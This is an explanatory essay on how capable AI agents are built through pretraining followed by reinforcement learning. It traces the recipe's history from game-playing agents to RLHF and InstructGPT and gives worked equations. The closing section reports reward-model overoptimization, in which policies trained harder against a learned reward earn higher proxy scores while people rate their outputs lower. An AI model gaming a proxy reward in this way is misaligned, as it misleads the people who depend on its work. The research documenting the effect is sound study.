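# Pretraining followed by reinforcement learning: whether it will remain the standard way to build capable AI agents

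## What the two-stage recipe is and what it would mean for it to dominate

An AI agent is a system that takes many actions in sequence to reach a goal, seeing the result of each. It might search the web and read what comes back, or edit a program, run the tests and edit again. Most capable agents in 2026 have a large language model at their core, a neural network that reads and writes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers train such a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, code and other data. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, is scored on its attempts, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

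The two-stage recipe is broad pretraining followed by RL that specialises the pretrained model for tasks. Researchers had stated it by 2022, and it is now so common that *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes RL for language models as "invariably initialized from a pretrained prior".

### What each stage changes in a model

An untrained network gives every token roughly the same probability. During pretraining, it predicts each next token in existing text, and the training algorithm adjusts its weights to make the true token more likely. Researchers measure progress by the pretraining loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each true token in text it has not seen. A lower loss means better predictions. A model that gave every true token a one-in-four chance would have a loss of log 4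 and a "perplexity" of 4, so researchers also call the loss log-perplexity.

The result is a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any document. To do that well, it has had to learn grammar, facts, programming and a good deal about how people work through problems. But it has not been trained to be useful, and it may follow a question with a second question, because many documents do. Still, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), describes the field's other methods as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus.

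All training after this point is post-training. Its simplest form is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model keeps predicting tokens, but on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour its developers want, such as questions followed by good answers. SFT changes what the model does by default. It is limited by the supply of examples, which people or other models have to produce. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) notes that good examples remain hard to get in quantity.

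RL needs no demonstrations. The model being trained is called a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible action a probability. It makes a complete attempt at a task, called a rollout, and a grader returns a score, called the reward. The grader may be another model trained to imitate human preferences, or a mechanical check, such as whether the answer is correct or the program passes its tests. A reward from a mechanical check is called a verifiable reward. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) distinguishes the stages by where their data comes from. Pretraining and SFT both imitate a fixed external dataset, whereas RL learns from the model's own output. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, lists solving science problems, writing code, and being a helpful, honest and harmless assistant among the things RL teaches. He notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*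 (2026) that the pretraining loss doesn't reflect any of this, because developers measure it on the raw pretrained model.

Shen and colleagues reproduced the whole process at small scale in chess. They pretrained small models on human games from the website Lichess, which taught the models to play the moves people tend to play, good and bad. They then used SFT to teach the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing one. Finally, they trained the models with RL on chess puzzles, giving a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise.

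When *DeepSeekMath* (2024) described an early mathematical model, RL added only a modest improvement after SFT. The base model, which had 7 billion parameters, solved 31.4% of MATH, a set of competition problems, when it could use Python. SFT on 776,000 examples raised that to 57.4%. RL on about 144,000 questions then raised the score without Python from 46.8% to 51.7%.

### What makes a system an agent

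Zhang and colleagues use decision processes to distinguish a chatbot from an agent. When developers train a model to give single answers, each episode has one step, in which the model responds to a prompt and a grader scores the response. An agent's episode has many steps. At each one, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, usually only in part, and chooses an action, which may be ordinary text or a tool call. The state then changes before the next step. Reward may come only at the end or also along the way, and training aims to maximise the expected total, with later rewards discounted.

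The environment consists of the agent's surroundings, its tools and the grader. It can be a simulated website, a software repository with its tests, or a real-world setting.

By this definition, a base model connected to a web browser is already an agent, though a poor one. Training has to make it good at tasks that have become very long. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows data from Microsoft AI on a million rollouts from one day of a production run. Mathematics and science problems took a median of 7 minutes and a single turn, while software engineering tasks took 93 minutes and 249 turns.

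### How a score changes a model

Most RL for language models rests on one idea, the policy gradient. In its basic form, which Zhang and colleagues trace to a 1992 algorithm called REINFORCE, it reads:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

θ is the model's weights, and J is its expected reward. π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives response a in situation s, and the gradient of its logarithm is the direction in which to move the weights to make that response more likely. R is the reward the response earned, and the baseline b is roughly what a typical response would have earned. A response becomes more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below, and a larger gap produces a larger change. The grader only has to supply a number, so a program that runs a test and reports pass or fail is enough,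 even if nobody can say how to write the passing answer.

An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which uses less compute because it doesn't need that network. In GRPO, the policy answers the same question several times, and the baseline is the group's average reward. Each rollout's "advantage" is its reward minus that average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

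If 4 rollouts in a group of 16 succeed (reward 1) and 12 fail (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. (The variance here is divided by the full group size, as *Dr. MAS* (2026) does; dividing by 15 would give +1.68 and −0.56.) The advantages sum to zero. If only one rollout had succeeded, its advantage would have been +3.87, so the method weights each success more heavily when successes are rare.

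Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If the model makes a mistake halfway through an attempt but recovers and succeeds, training reinforces the mistake along with the recovery, and only averaging over many rollouts separates the two. *DeepSeekMath* also limits how far one update can change the token probabilities and adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

### Why RL needs a good starting point

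If all 16 rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the group doesn't change the model. *F-GRPO* (2026) notes that the same happens when all 16 succeed. The model therefore learns from a group only when its results are mixed.

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses sparse rewards using the chance of at least one success in K tries, which is 1 − (1 − p)^K for a policy that succeeds with probability p on each try. This quantity, called pass@k, is also a common measure of what a model can do given several attempts. With groups of 16 tries, a policy that succeeds once in 1,000 tries gets a signal from about 1.6% of its groups. The share rises to 15% for a policy that succeeds once in 100 tries and 81% for one that succeeds once in 10.

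At 1.6%, the weaker policy needs about 63 groups, or roughly 1,000 rollouts, to get one group it can learn from. If a rollout lasts 93 minutes, that is more than 1,500 hours of agent time.

An untrained network has a far lower chance of success. The chess models write each move as four tokens from a vocabulary of 81, so a policy choosing tokens at random would write the correct move about once in 43 million tries. Ordinary language models have vocabularies of many thousands of tokens and write answers that run to pages. Shen and colleagues argue that learning from experience alone is not yet practical for these models because the space of actions is enormous and a random policy almost never earns a reward. Pretraining raises p from effectively zero to a level RL can work with.

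A controlled experiment shows how abrupt the threshold can be. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given tip. With three branches of three nodes each, the model began with a success rate of about 20% and learned the task under all four RL methods they tried. With ten branches of ten nodes, it never succeeded at the start, and its success rate was still zero after training with each method. Three of the four were recent methods designed to help with sparse rewards by crediting intermediate steps or encouraging varied attempts. They failed largely because a step gets credit only if some attempt that includes it eventually succeeds.

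The plain algorithm did learn the hard version once the two researchers mixed in easier graphs with five branches of five nodes. Mixing in graphs with only two branches instead taught the model to check two branches and stop. The experiment used one small model on a toy problem and deliberately excluded SFT, which might also have worked. Even so, it shows that whether a model is a good starting point depends on its tasks too, so developers can improve the model or change the tasks. They can also give the model hints. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* proves that, for a fixed number of rollouts, using some for hinted retries raises the chance of finding a success exactly when the hinted success rate is higher than the unhinted one.

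Sparse reward is also a problem in realistic agent work. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an RL run that trained a 14-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. The run was stable, but the model gained no new ability to fix bugs. Its average reward was about 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at step 146, and only about 5% of rollouts passed any test. The model also had only about 280 problems to learn from, and with only a single final score, the training could not identify which of about ten turns had mattered.

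### Three meanings of "dominant"

People who say this recipe dominates may mean that nearly all leading agents go through both stages, that RL uses most of the compute, or that RL produces most of the gain in ability. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

Few people dispute that nearly all capable AI agents are built with both stages. This is a modest claim, because a model with a week of RL at the end of its training would satisfy it.

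Estimates support the compute claim. A chart by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, which Lambert reproduces, shows pretraining falling from 67% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the last quarter of 2026, while post-training and RL rise from 5% to 55%. But Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that final training runs made up a small share of research and development compute at all three companies it examined, so a lab's total compute is weak evidence of how it trained any one model. RL's large share can also reflect how much compute the method needs, which Lambert attributes partly to long rollouts that fill memory, graders that are language models, and tasks that last for hours.

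The best single example supporting the claim about ability is a pair of OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3, which had about the same pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the difference to RL. SemiAnalysis goes further and attributes 18 months of OpenAI's progress to post-training and RL on one unchanged base model.

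One company's work on one base model is weak evidence for a general rule, though. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models whose weights anyone can download, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. With the base model's perplexity held fixed, scores rose 52% as fast as the overall frontier of such models, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. That gain reflects every improvement outside pretraining, not just RL. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

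By late 2026, it was clear that a stage could dominate in one of the three senses without dominating in the others. Pretraining's estimated share of compute was shrinking to 7%, but its results were improving faster than before. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*) calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A stage can therefore use little of the compute and still produce much of the progress. We also can't tell which stage matters more overall from which one a lab favours. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI prioritised post-training for GPT-5 because additional spending there brought better returns, but this doesn't show which stage contributed more in total.

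A deeper difficulty with dividing up the credit is that the gains from pretraining and RL multiply, so no method that adds them up can be fully fair to either stage. Suppose better pretraining lifts a policy's success rate on some task from one in 1,000 to one in 10, and RL then lifts it to nine in 10. Measured in percentage points, RL accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Without the better base model, however, RL would have had a signal from only 1.6% of its groups and might have made no progress.

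Whether the recipe remains the standard way to build agents therefore depends mainly on the first meaning, that leading agents go through both stages. It could remain standard even if compute and gains shifted back towards pretraining.

### How the recipe could lose its place

Five developments could end or hollow out the recipe's lead:

- RL could stop paying, if further spending on it buys too little improvement, which is the worry behind the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*.
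- Another method could replace RL, and one candidate is on-policy distillation, in which a student model trains on its own outputs while a teacher model scores every token, though in the 2026 recipes that Lambert describes the teachers still come out of RL.
- Something could replace pretraining, most radically by having agents learn from experience alone, as the program AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself.
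- The stages could merge until "first" and "then" no longer describe the process, a possibility that Pachocki raised when, as The Decoder reported, he questioned whether they should count as separate at all.
- Learning could move to the time of use, through continual learning, meaning lasting improvement of a model from its experience after release.

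## Agents trained from scratch and the case for a pretrained start, 2013 to 2022

For most of the 2010s, the best-known learning agents had little or no pretraining. Researchers often started with a randomly initialized network and trained it in a game with RL alone. This only worked in games where even clumsy play earned some reward. Most Atari games, Go and Dota 2 were suitable, given enough computing power and sometimes a good deal of help. StarCraft and Minecraft were much harder, and they provided the best early evidence for pretraining agents before RL.

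### Atari games from raw pixels

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes how DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, trained neural networks to play seven games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The networks received only the screen images, the score, a signal when the game ended and the list of possible actions. DeepMind used the same architecture and settings for every game. The method beat all earlier learning methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three.

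The network learned to estimate a quantity called Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect from taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible afterwards. Correct estimates have to agree with each other from one step to the next:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\big]$$

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation and γ discounts later rewards. Training moves the left side towards the right side, so credit for a point gradually spreads back to the moves that led to it. At first the agent chose every action at random. Over the first million frames, Mnih and colleagues reduced the share of random actions to 10%, and kept it there for the rest of the 10 million frames.

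An agent can start learning a game like Breakout by playing at random, because the paddle sometimes hits the ball and every brick hit scores points. Advancing the emulator by a frame also took much less computation than choosing an action, so Mnih and colleagues repeated each action for several frames, which let the agent play more games in the same time.

The method did badly where points were rare. Hosu and Rebedea, in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016), got much better results on two of the hardest games, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, by starting some of the agent's attempts from positions that human players had reached. The agent would rarely have found these positions by exploring on its own. Another solution came in 2020, when a program succeeded on 57 Atari games using a "meta-controller" to manage learning across them,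 according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

### LeCun's cake

Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, doubted that such results would carry over to the real world. At the 2016 NIPS conference, he compared intelligence to a cake. According to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019), unsupervised learning was the bulk of the cake, supervised learning the icing, and RL only the cherry on top.

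In the slides for *A Path to AI*, LeCun (2017) compared learning methods by how much information they give the machine to learn from. He estimated that RL provides a few bits for some samples, because the machine predicts only an occasional reward, while supervised learning provides 10 to 10,000 bits per sample through human-provided labels. Learning to predict missing or future parts of the input, such as the next frames of a video, provides millions of bits, though he warned that they were unreliable. He argued that training a large network takes a lot of information, and that machines would acquire common sense by learning to predict what they observe.

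LeCun added that this was "not a jab at RL", which his own laboratory used. His count also doesn't show how much each bit improves a model's skill. A few bits of reward can change behaviour a great deal if they select the right response from many that a model can already produce. His cake analogy matched the order of the later training stages, but not all the methods. He expected a lot from generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones, whereas the base models behind most of today's agents learn mainly by predicting text.

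### Go and chess without human games

The original AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in March 2016. DeepMind had first trained its policy network to predict the moves of human experts, then refined it with RL. This was an early form of pretraining followed by RL, though the first stage covered only one board game.

In 2017, DeepMind removed that stage with AlphaGo Zero, which began with random weights and the rules of Go and learned by playing itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that it played 4.9 million games in about three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

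The program trained its network on the results of its own search. The network took a board position and produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. Before every move, the program ran 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, using the network to guide them towards promising moves. The move probabilities from this search were usually much better than the network's own. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's probabilities and to predict the actual winner. The improved network made the next search better, and the cycle repeated.

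Go suits this method well. One side wins every game, so even two random players produce the mix of success and failure that RL needs. The search also supplied a target for every move, which gave much richer feedback than one result per game. Both advantages depended on a fast simulator with exact rules.

To compare self-play with human data, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict expert moves. It played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within 24 hours. That experiment compared RL with imitation alone. AlphaGo Master is a closer test of imitation followed by RL, because it used human data with an algorithm and architecture similar to AlphaGo Zero's. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for about 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11. Master also used features designed by hand, so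 the human games may not explain the whole difference, but the result fits Silver and colleagues' warning that expert data may impose a ceiling on performance.

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaZero surpassed Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. The fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish. The four hours are a little misleading, because 5,000 of Google's AI chips were generating games at the same time, for a total of about 20,000 chip-hours.

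These results persuaded many people that human knowledge was unnecessary. The computer scientist Satinder Singh wrote that systems based on RL "can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise" (quoted in Axios, *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans*, 2017).

### Dota 2 by self-play

OpenAI used self-play to train OpenAI Five, an agent for Dota 2. In this game, two teams of five heroes fight in real time, and each team sees only part of the map. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that it also won 99.4% of 7,257 public games. Those wins include games that its opponents abandoned.

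OpenAI trained its Dota 2 agent, OpenAI Five, with PPO for 180 days spread over ten months, updating it every two seconds on roughly 2 million frames of play. The latest policy played against itself in most games and against older versions in about 20%.

Berner and colleagues didn't pretrain OpenAI Five on human games. *The Paradigm*, a blog post by jbetker (2025), lists OpenAI Five among systems that began with large-scale data gathering, but it belongs with AlphaZero, which also learned without human games.

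The agent still relied on human knowledge in other ways. The team used its knowledge of the game to reward useful intermediate events, such as collecting resources, and found this extra reward important for successful training. Hand-written rules decided the order in which heroes bought items. The agent received game data in numerical form instead of pixels, and the matches used only 17 of the 117 heroes. Berner and colleagues hypothesise that their methods can solve any continuous two-team, zero-sum environment that developers can simulate in parallel across hundreds of thousands of instances, a description that fits very little office work.

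### Why StarCraft needed imitation

DeepMind's AlphaStar, from the same year, instead supports a pretrained start. StarCraft II is a real-time war game in which players build an economy and command hundreds of units. Before starting RL, DeepMind trained the network to imitate human players, using 971,000 recorded games by the top 22% of players, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025). Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues found in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that imitation alone produced an agent better than 84% of ranked human players, and that after 44 days of RL it was better than 99.8%.

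"Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning" explains the need for human data with an example. A policy that has learned to fight with ground units will at first build aircraft badly and lose more often, so training discourages it from trying them. Random exploration almost never produces the precise series of steps, over thousands of moves, that the policy would need to carry out before aircraft brought any benefit.

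Vinyals and colleagues ran a smaller version of the training, with one map and one match-up, to test how much the human data mattered. They rated the agents on an Elo scale where a bot that never acts scored 0 and the game's "Very Easy" bot scored 418. An agent trained without human data reached 149, while one trained only by imitation reached 936. Starting RL from the imitating agent raised the rating only to 1,020, but adding a penalty for drifting from the human-like policy raised it to 1,400. The rating rose to 1,540 when the agent also received information about human strategies, such as the order in which a player constructed buildings.

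Most of the gain over imitation therefore came from continuing to use human play during RL. A good starting point alone was not enough, because RL could quickly remove useful behaviors that had not yet led to reward.

The table compares the four games, using figures from Berner and colleagues for the first three and from Vinyals and colleagues for StarCraft.

| Game | Choices at each step | Length of a game | Can players see everything? | Human games used to train the agent |
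|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 35 | About 80 moves | Yes | None |
| Go | About 250 | About 150 moves | Yes | None |
| Dota 2 | 8,000 to 80,000 | About 20,000 steps | No | None |
| StarCraft II | About 10^26 | Thousands of actions | No | 971,000 |

Dota 2 also has hidden information and long games, so these can't explain the difference by themselves. StarCraft has far more possible actions, and its strategies can form cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. An agent that plays only against its latest version can go around such a cycle without improving. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaStar in a "league", where some agents were trained only to find weaknesses in others. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) cites this league in explaining why self-play alone was enough for backgammon and Go but not for StarCraft.

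The two companies also supplied human strategy in different ways. Berner and colleagues note that OpenAI scripted decisions such as which items to buy, while AlphaStar learned comparable decisions, such as what to build first, with the help of statistics from human games. Neither project shows what RL can do in a complex game without human guidance. AlphaStar's rating of 149 without human data shows that human data greatly reduced the exploration needed, but it doesn't prove that learning from scratch is impossible in StarCraft, because the test stopped at 10^10 steps.

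Across these games, human data seems to help most when an agent can't find rewards by itself. The data may be unnecessary or even a hindrance when exploration is easy and the agent can learn from every game, as in Go.

### The case for RL as fine-tuning

In January 2022, the short blog post *Reinforcement Learning as a fine-tuning paradigm* turned this pattern into a general proposal. It recommends using RL to add abilities to a general-purpose pretrained model, not to build intelligence from nothing. The author was probably Ankesh Anand, a PhD student at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, who used almost the same phrase in a comment on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety.

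The argument starts from how much an agent trained from scratch has to learn: how to see, how physics works, what its actions do and, for some tasks, how language works, as well as how to maximise its reward. A simulator makes this feasible because it supplies unlimited data about a small, simple world. The real world is more complicated, and data about it takes time and money to collect. The author calls this dependence on simulators the "simulation trap".

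The proposed solution is to use pretraining on internet data to supply knowledge of the world and to use RL only to optimise a reward, which it does well even when the reward function is unknown.

The author also explains why prompting and SFT would not be enough. A prompt has room for only a few examples. After SFT, a model may match the style of its examples but still get facts wrong, and it will struggle to do better than the people who wrote those examples. RL can optimize for the real goal directly, using a model of human preferences as the grader if nobody can write that goal as a formula.

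The reasoning was stronger than the evidence in early 2022, when the claim that RL could turn a broadly pretrained model into a capable agent was largely a prediction. The main example was OpenAI's work on writing summaries with human feedback, where each attempt has only one step. For agents, the author cited WebGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that browses the web, and a robot-arm system called CLIPort, but acknowledged that both learned mostly by imitation. AlphaStar did combine imitation with RL over many steps, but it learned in the kind of simulator that the proposal was meant to avoid.

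### A test in Minecraft

OpenAI published a good test five months later in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) tried to train an agent to play Minecraft, an open-ended game in which players gather materials and make tools from them. They wanted it to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting in a new world. Skilled players usually need more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions. The agent had to use a mouse and keyboard as people do, which makes random exploration nearly hopeless. Even when the agent is facing a tree, collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row. Baker and colleagues put the chance of a random policy doing this at one in 2^60, or about one in a billion billion.

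The internet has plenty of Minecraft videos, but they don't record which keys the player pressed. The team solved this in three steps:

1. Contractors played the game while software recorded their screens and inputs. The team used 1,962 hours of this play to train a model that infers the player's action from the frames before and after it. The model identified keypresses with 90.6% accuracy.
2. The team collected about 270,000 hours of online video, filtered it down to about 70,000 usable hours, and used the model to label every action.
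3. They trained a new network to predict each action from past frames only. This is pretraining in the same sense as for a language model, with keypresses and mouse movements in place of words.

Inferring an action is much easier than predicting it, because the model has access to what happened next, so a fairly small labelled set could make a huge unlabelled one usable. In a smaller test, gains from adding contractor play largely levelled off after 100 hours.

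The pretrained agent could chop down trees, but it averaged only 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. Baker and colleagues then trained it with RL for about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, rewarding it for each item on the way to the pickaxe.

| Starting point for RL | Approximate reward reached | How far the agent got |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost none | Never learned to collect logs reliably |
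| Pretrained on video | 13 | Mined iron ore and made furnaces, but could not smelt iron |
| Pretrained, then fine-tuned on videos of the early game | 25 | Made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |

The best agent also made iron pickaxes in over 80% of episodes and found diamonds in almost 20%. Human players with the same goal did so in 57% and 15%, but they made a diamond pickaxe more often than the agent did, in 12% of episodes.

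The middle row shows the limits of pretraining. The agent never learned to smelt iron, although pretraining had helped it overcome many earlier obstacles. Baker and colleagues think this was because the agent was initially too unlikely to smelt iron, even when it had the right materials.

Developers can't choose a starting model for RL just by picking the one that scores highest before RL. Fine-tuning on recordings of the contractors building houses made the agent produce 213 times as many crafting tables, while fine-tuning on early-game videos produced only 2.5 times as many. In preliminary experiments, however, the early-game version did better once RL began.

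Forgetting was a problem here too. When the team removed the penalty for drifting from the pretrained policy, progress stalled after 100,000 episodes. The agent seemed to lose skills it would need later while practising those that already earned reward. AlphaStar had needed a similar penalty.

This is strong evidence that a pretrained start can make RL work on a task where a random start fails. It is less useful for comparing how much computing the two approaches need, because the pretrained agents had also benefited from the computing used in pretraining, which took about nine days on 720 graphics processors for the largest model. The experiment also covered only one game, and the agents were rewarded for steps along the way to the goal.

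### What remained to test

The January 2022 post's description of where the field was heading has held up well. Li, Ni and colleagues observe in *RL Fine-Tuning Is a Stability–Plasticity Problem* that training from scratch is becoming rare in modern RL, in both robotics and language models, although in 2025 some researchers returned to the idea of learning mainly from experience.

Some of the post's claims were specific enough for later experiments to test. Based on the summarisation results, its author wrote that RL fine-tuning scales better than prompting or SFT. Researchers could test that by applying each method to models of different sizes and comparing the gains.

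The author also described RL both as adding capabilities and as amplifying them, which lead to different predictions. If RL only amplifies what a base model can already do, the base model should solve the same problems as the trained model when given enough attempts, whereas if RL adds capabilities, the base model should fail on some of those problems however many times it tries. Researchers can look for this difference with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts.

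The claim that pretraining would let RL work without simulators had the least support. Even after pretraining, the Minecraft agent practised for the equivalent of more than 20 years of continuous play. A developer can fit that much practice into a reasonable time by running many copies of a game at once, but not by running one robot or waiting for one company's customers to respond. Whether pretraining reduces the number of attempts enough to do without simulators depends on the task and on how quickly and cheaply someone can score each attempt.

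## From human preferences to checkable answers, 2020 to early 2025

Unlike games, most of the tasks people want a language model to do have no built-in score. Nobody can write a formula for a good summary, and an RL run needs far more grades than people could give by hand. Between 2020 and 2022, OpenAI addressed this by training a second model to predict human judgements and using its predictions as the reward. This method, RL from human feedback (RLHF), made language models much more useful. But the RL stage stayed short because the learned reward became misleading when a policy optimised it too hard. RL became a large part of training only after developers turned to problems whose answers a program could check.

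### Learning a reward from comparisons

Researchers first developed RLHF for simulated robots and Atari games. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used it to train models to summarise Reddit posts. They started with a pretrained model in the style of GPT-3 and fine-tuned it on summaries by the posts' own writers. They argued that SFT is poorly suited to producing good summaries because its objective doesn't distinguish a made-up fact from a harmless choice of synonym, and because it teaches the model to imitate bad summaries along with good ones.

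Labellers then read posts with pairs of summaries and chose the better summary in each pair. The team collected about 65,000 of these comparisons and used them to train a reward model, which was a copy of the fine-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. For each comparison, the training loss is:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here x is the post, y_w is the summary the labeller preferred, y_l is the other one and r is the reward model's score. The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. A difference of 0 means a labeller is equally likely to choose either summary, and a difference of 1 means a 73% chance of choosing the one with the higher score. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible.

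In the last step, the fine-tuned model wrote summaries, the reward model scored them, and PPO made high-scoring summaries more likely. The full reward also included a penalty for drifting from the starting point:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

If the policy makes a summary 100 times as likely as the fine-tuned model did, the penalty is β × log 100, or about 4.6β. The average of this logarithm over the policy's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. AlphaStar and the Minecraft agent needed similar penalties to avoid losing skills. In RLHF, the penalty also helps keep the reward model's scores reliable, because it keeps the policy's summaries similar to those in the reward model's training data.

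In Stiennon and colleagues' experiment, labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times as large. For a 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model, the figure was about 65%, even after correcting for its longer summaries. But the researchers couldn't afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations for SFT, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from RL and how much from the extra human effort.

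### A browsing agent that hardly needed RL

OpenAI soon applied the same method to an agent. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only browser in which it could search, follow links, scroll and quote passages. After up to 100 actions, it had to write an answer supported by its quotations. The base model couldn't issue valid browser commands, so the team first fine-tuned it on about 6,000 human demonstrations. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons between answers and used most of them to train a reward model.

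They tried using that reward model for RL and for best-of-n sampling, in which the SFT model answers the question many times and the reward model picks one of the answers. People preferred the RL model's answers to the SFT model's 58% of the time. With best-of-64 sampling and no RL, the figure was 68%, and adding RL to the sampling brought little further benefit.

OpenAI's best browsing agent of 2021 therefore used no RL, and people preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. Sampling multiplies the compute needed for every question, whereas RL needs extra compute only once, during training. Nakano and colleagues also report that tuning the SFT model more carefully closed much of the initial gap between it and the RL model.

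### InstructGPT

A few months later, OpenAI used RLHF to make GPT-3 follow a wide range of instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting models, called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example responses for SFT and then ranked between four and nine outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts. Ranking saved labour because one ranking of nine outputs gives 36 pairwise comparisons. PPO then trained the model on 31,000 further prompts. Each episode consisted of one prompt and one response, so the model was not trained to act as an agent.

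Labellers preferred the output of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion parameters, they preferred its output 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the desired behaviour.

SFT and RL took far less computing than pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations a second). SFT on the largest model took 4.9, about 0.1% as much, and RL took 60, about 1.6%. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on this kind of training was more cost-effective than building larger models.

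Labellers judged how helpful each response was, so their preference for the small model doesn't show that it had more knowledge than GPT-3. GPT-3 often had the information needed to help but continued the prompt as if it were a document. When asked in French for a short story about a frog, it produced more requests for stories. Part of the improvement came from SFT, since labellers already preferred the SFT model's responses to GPT-3's before any RL.

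RLHF made the model worse on some academic benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation. A stronger drift penalty didn't fully fix this. Mixing updates on the original pretraining data into the RL stage worked better, though some losses remained. So even InstructGPT, which Lambert calls the canonical three-step recipe, didn't completely separate pretraining from RL.

### Why more RL could make a model worse

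Although 1.6% of the pretraining compute had achieved so much, the summarisation study had already shown a problem with spending more. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against the same reward model, some more heavily than others. Light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, and eventually people tended to give lower ratings to summaries that got higher scores from the reward model.

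Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect. Doing so with human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, from which smaller "proxy" reward models learned. The researchers then trained a policy against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell along this curve:

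$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

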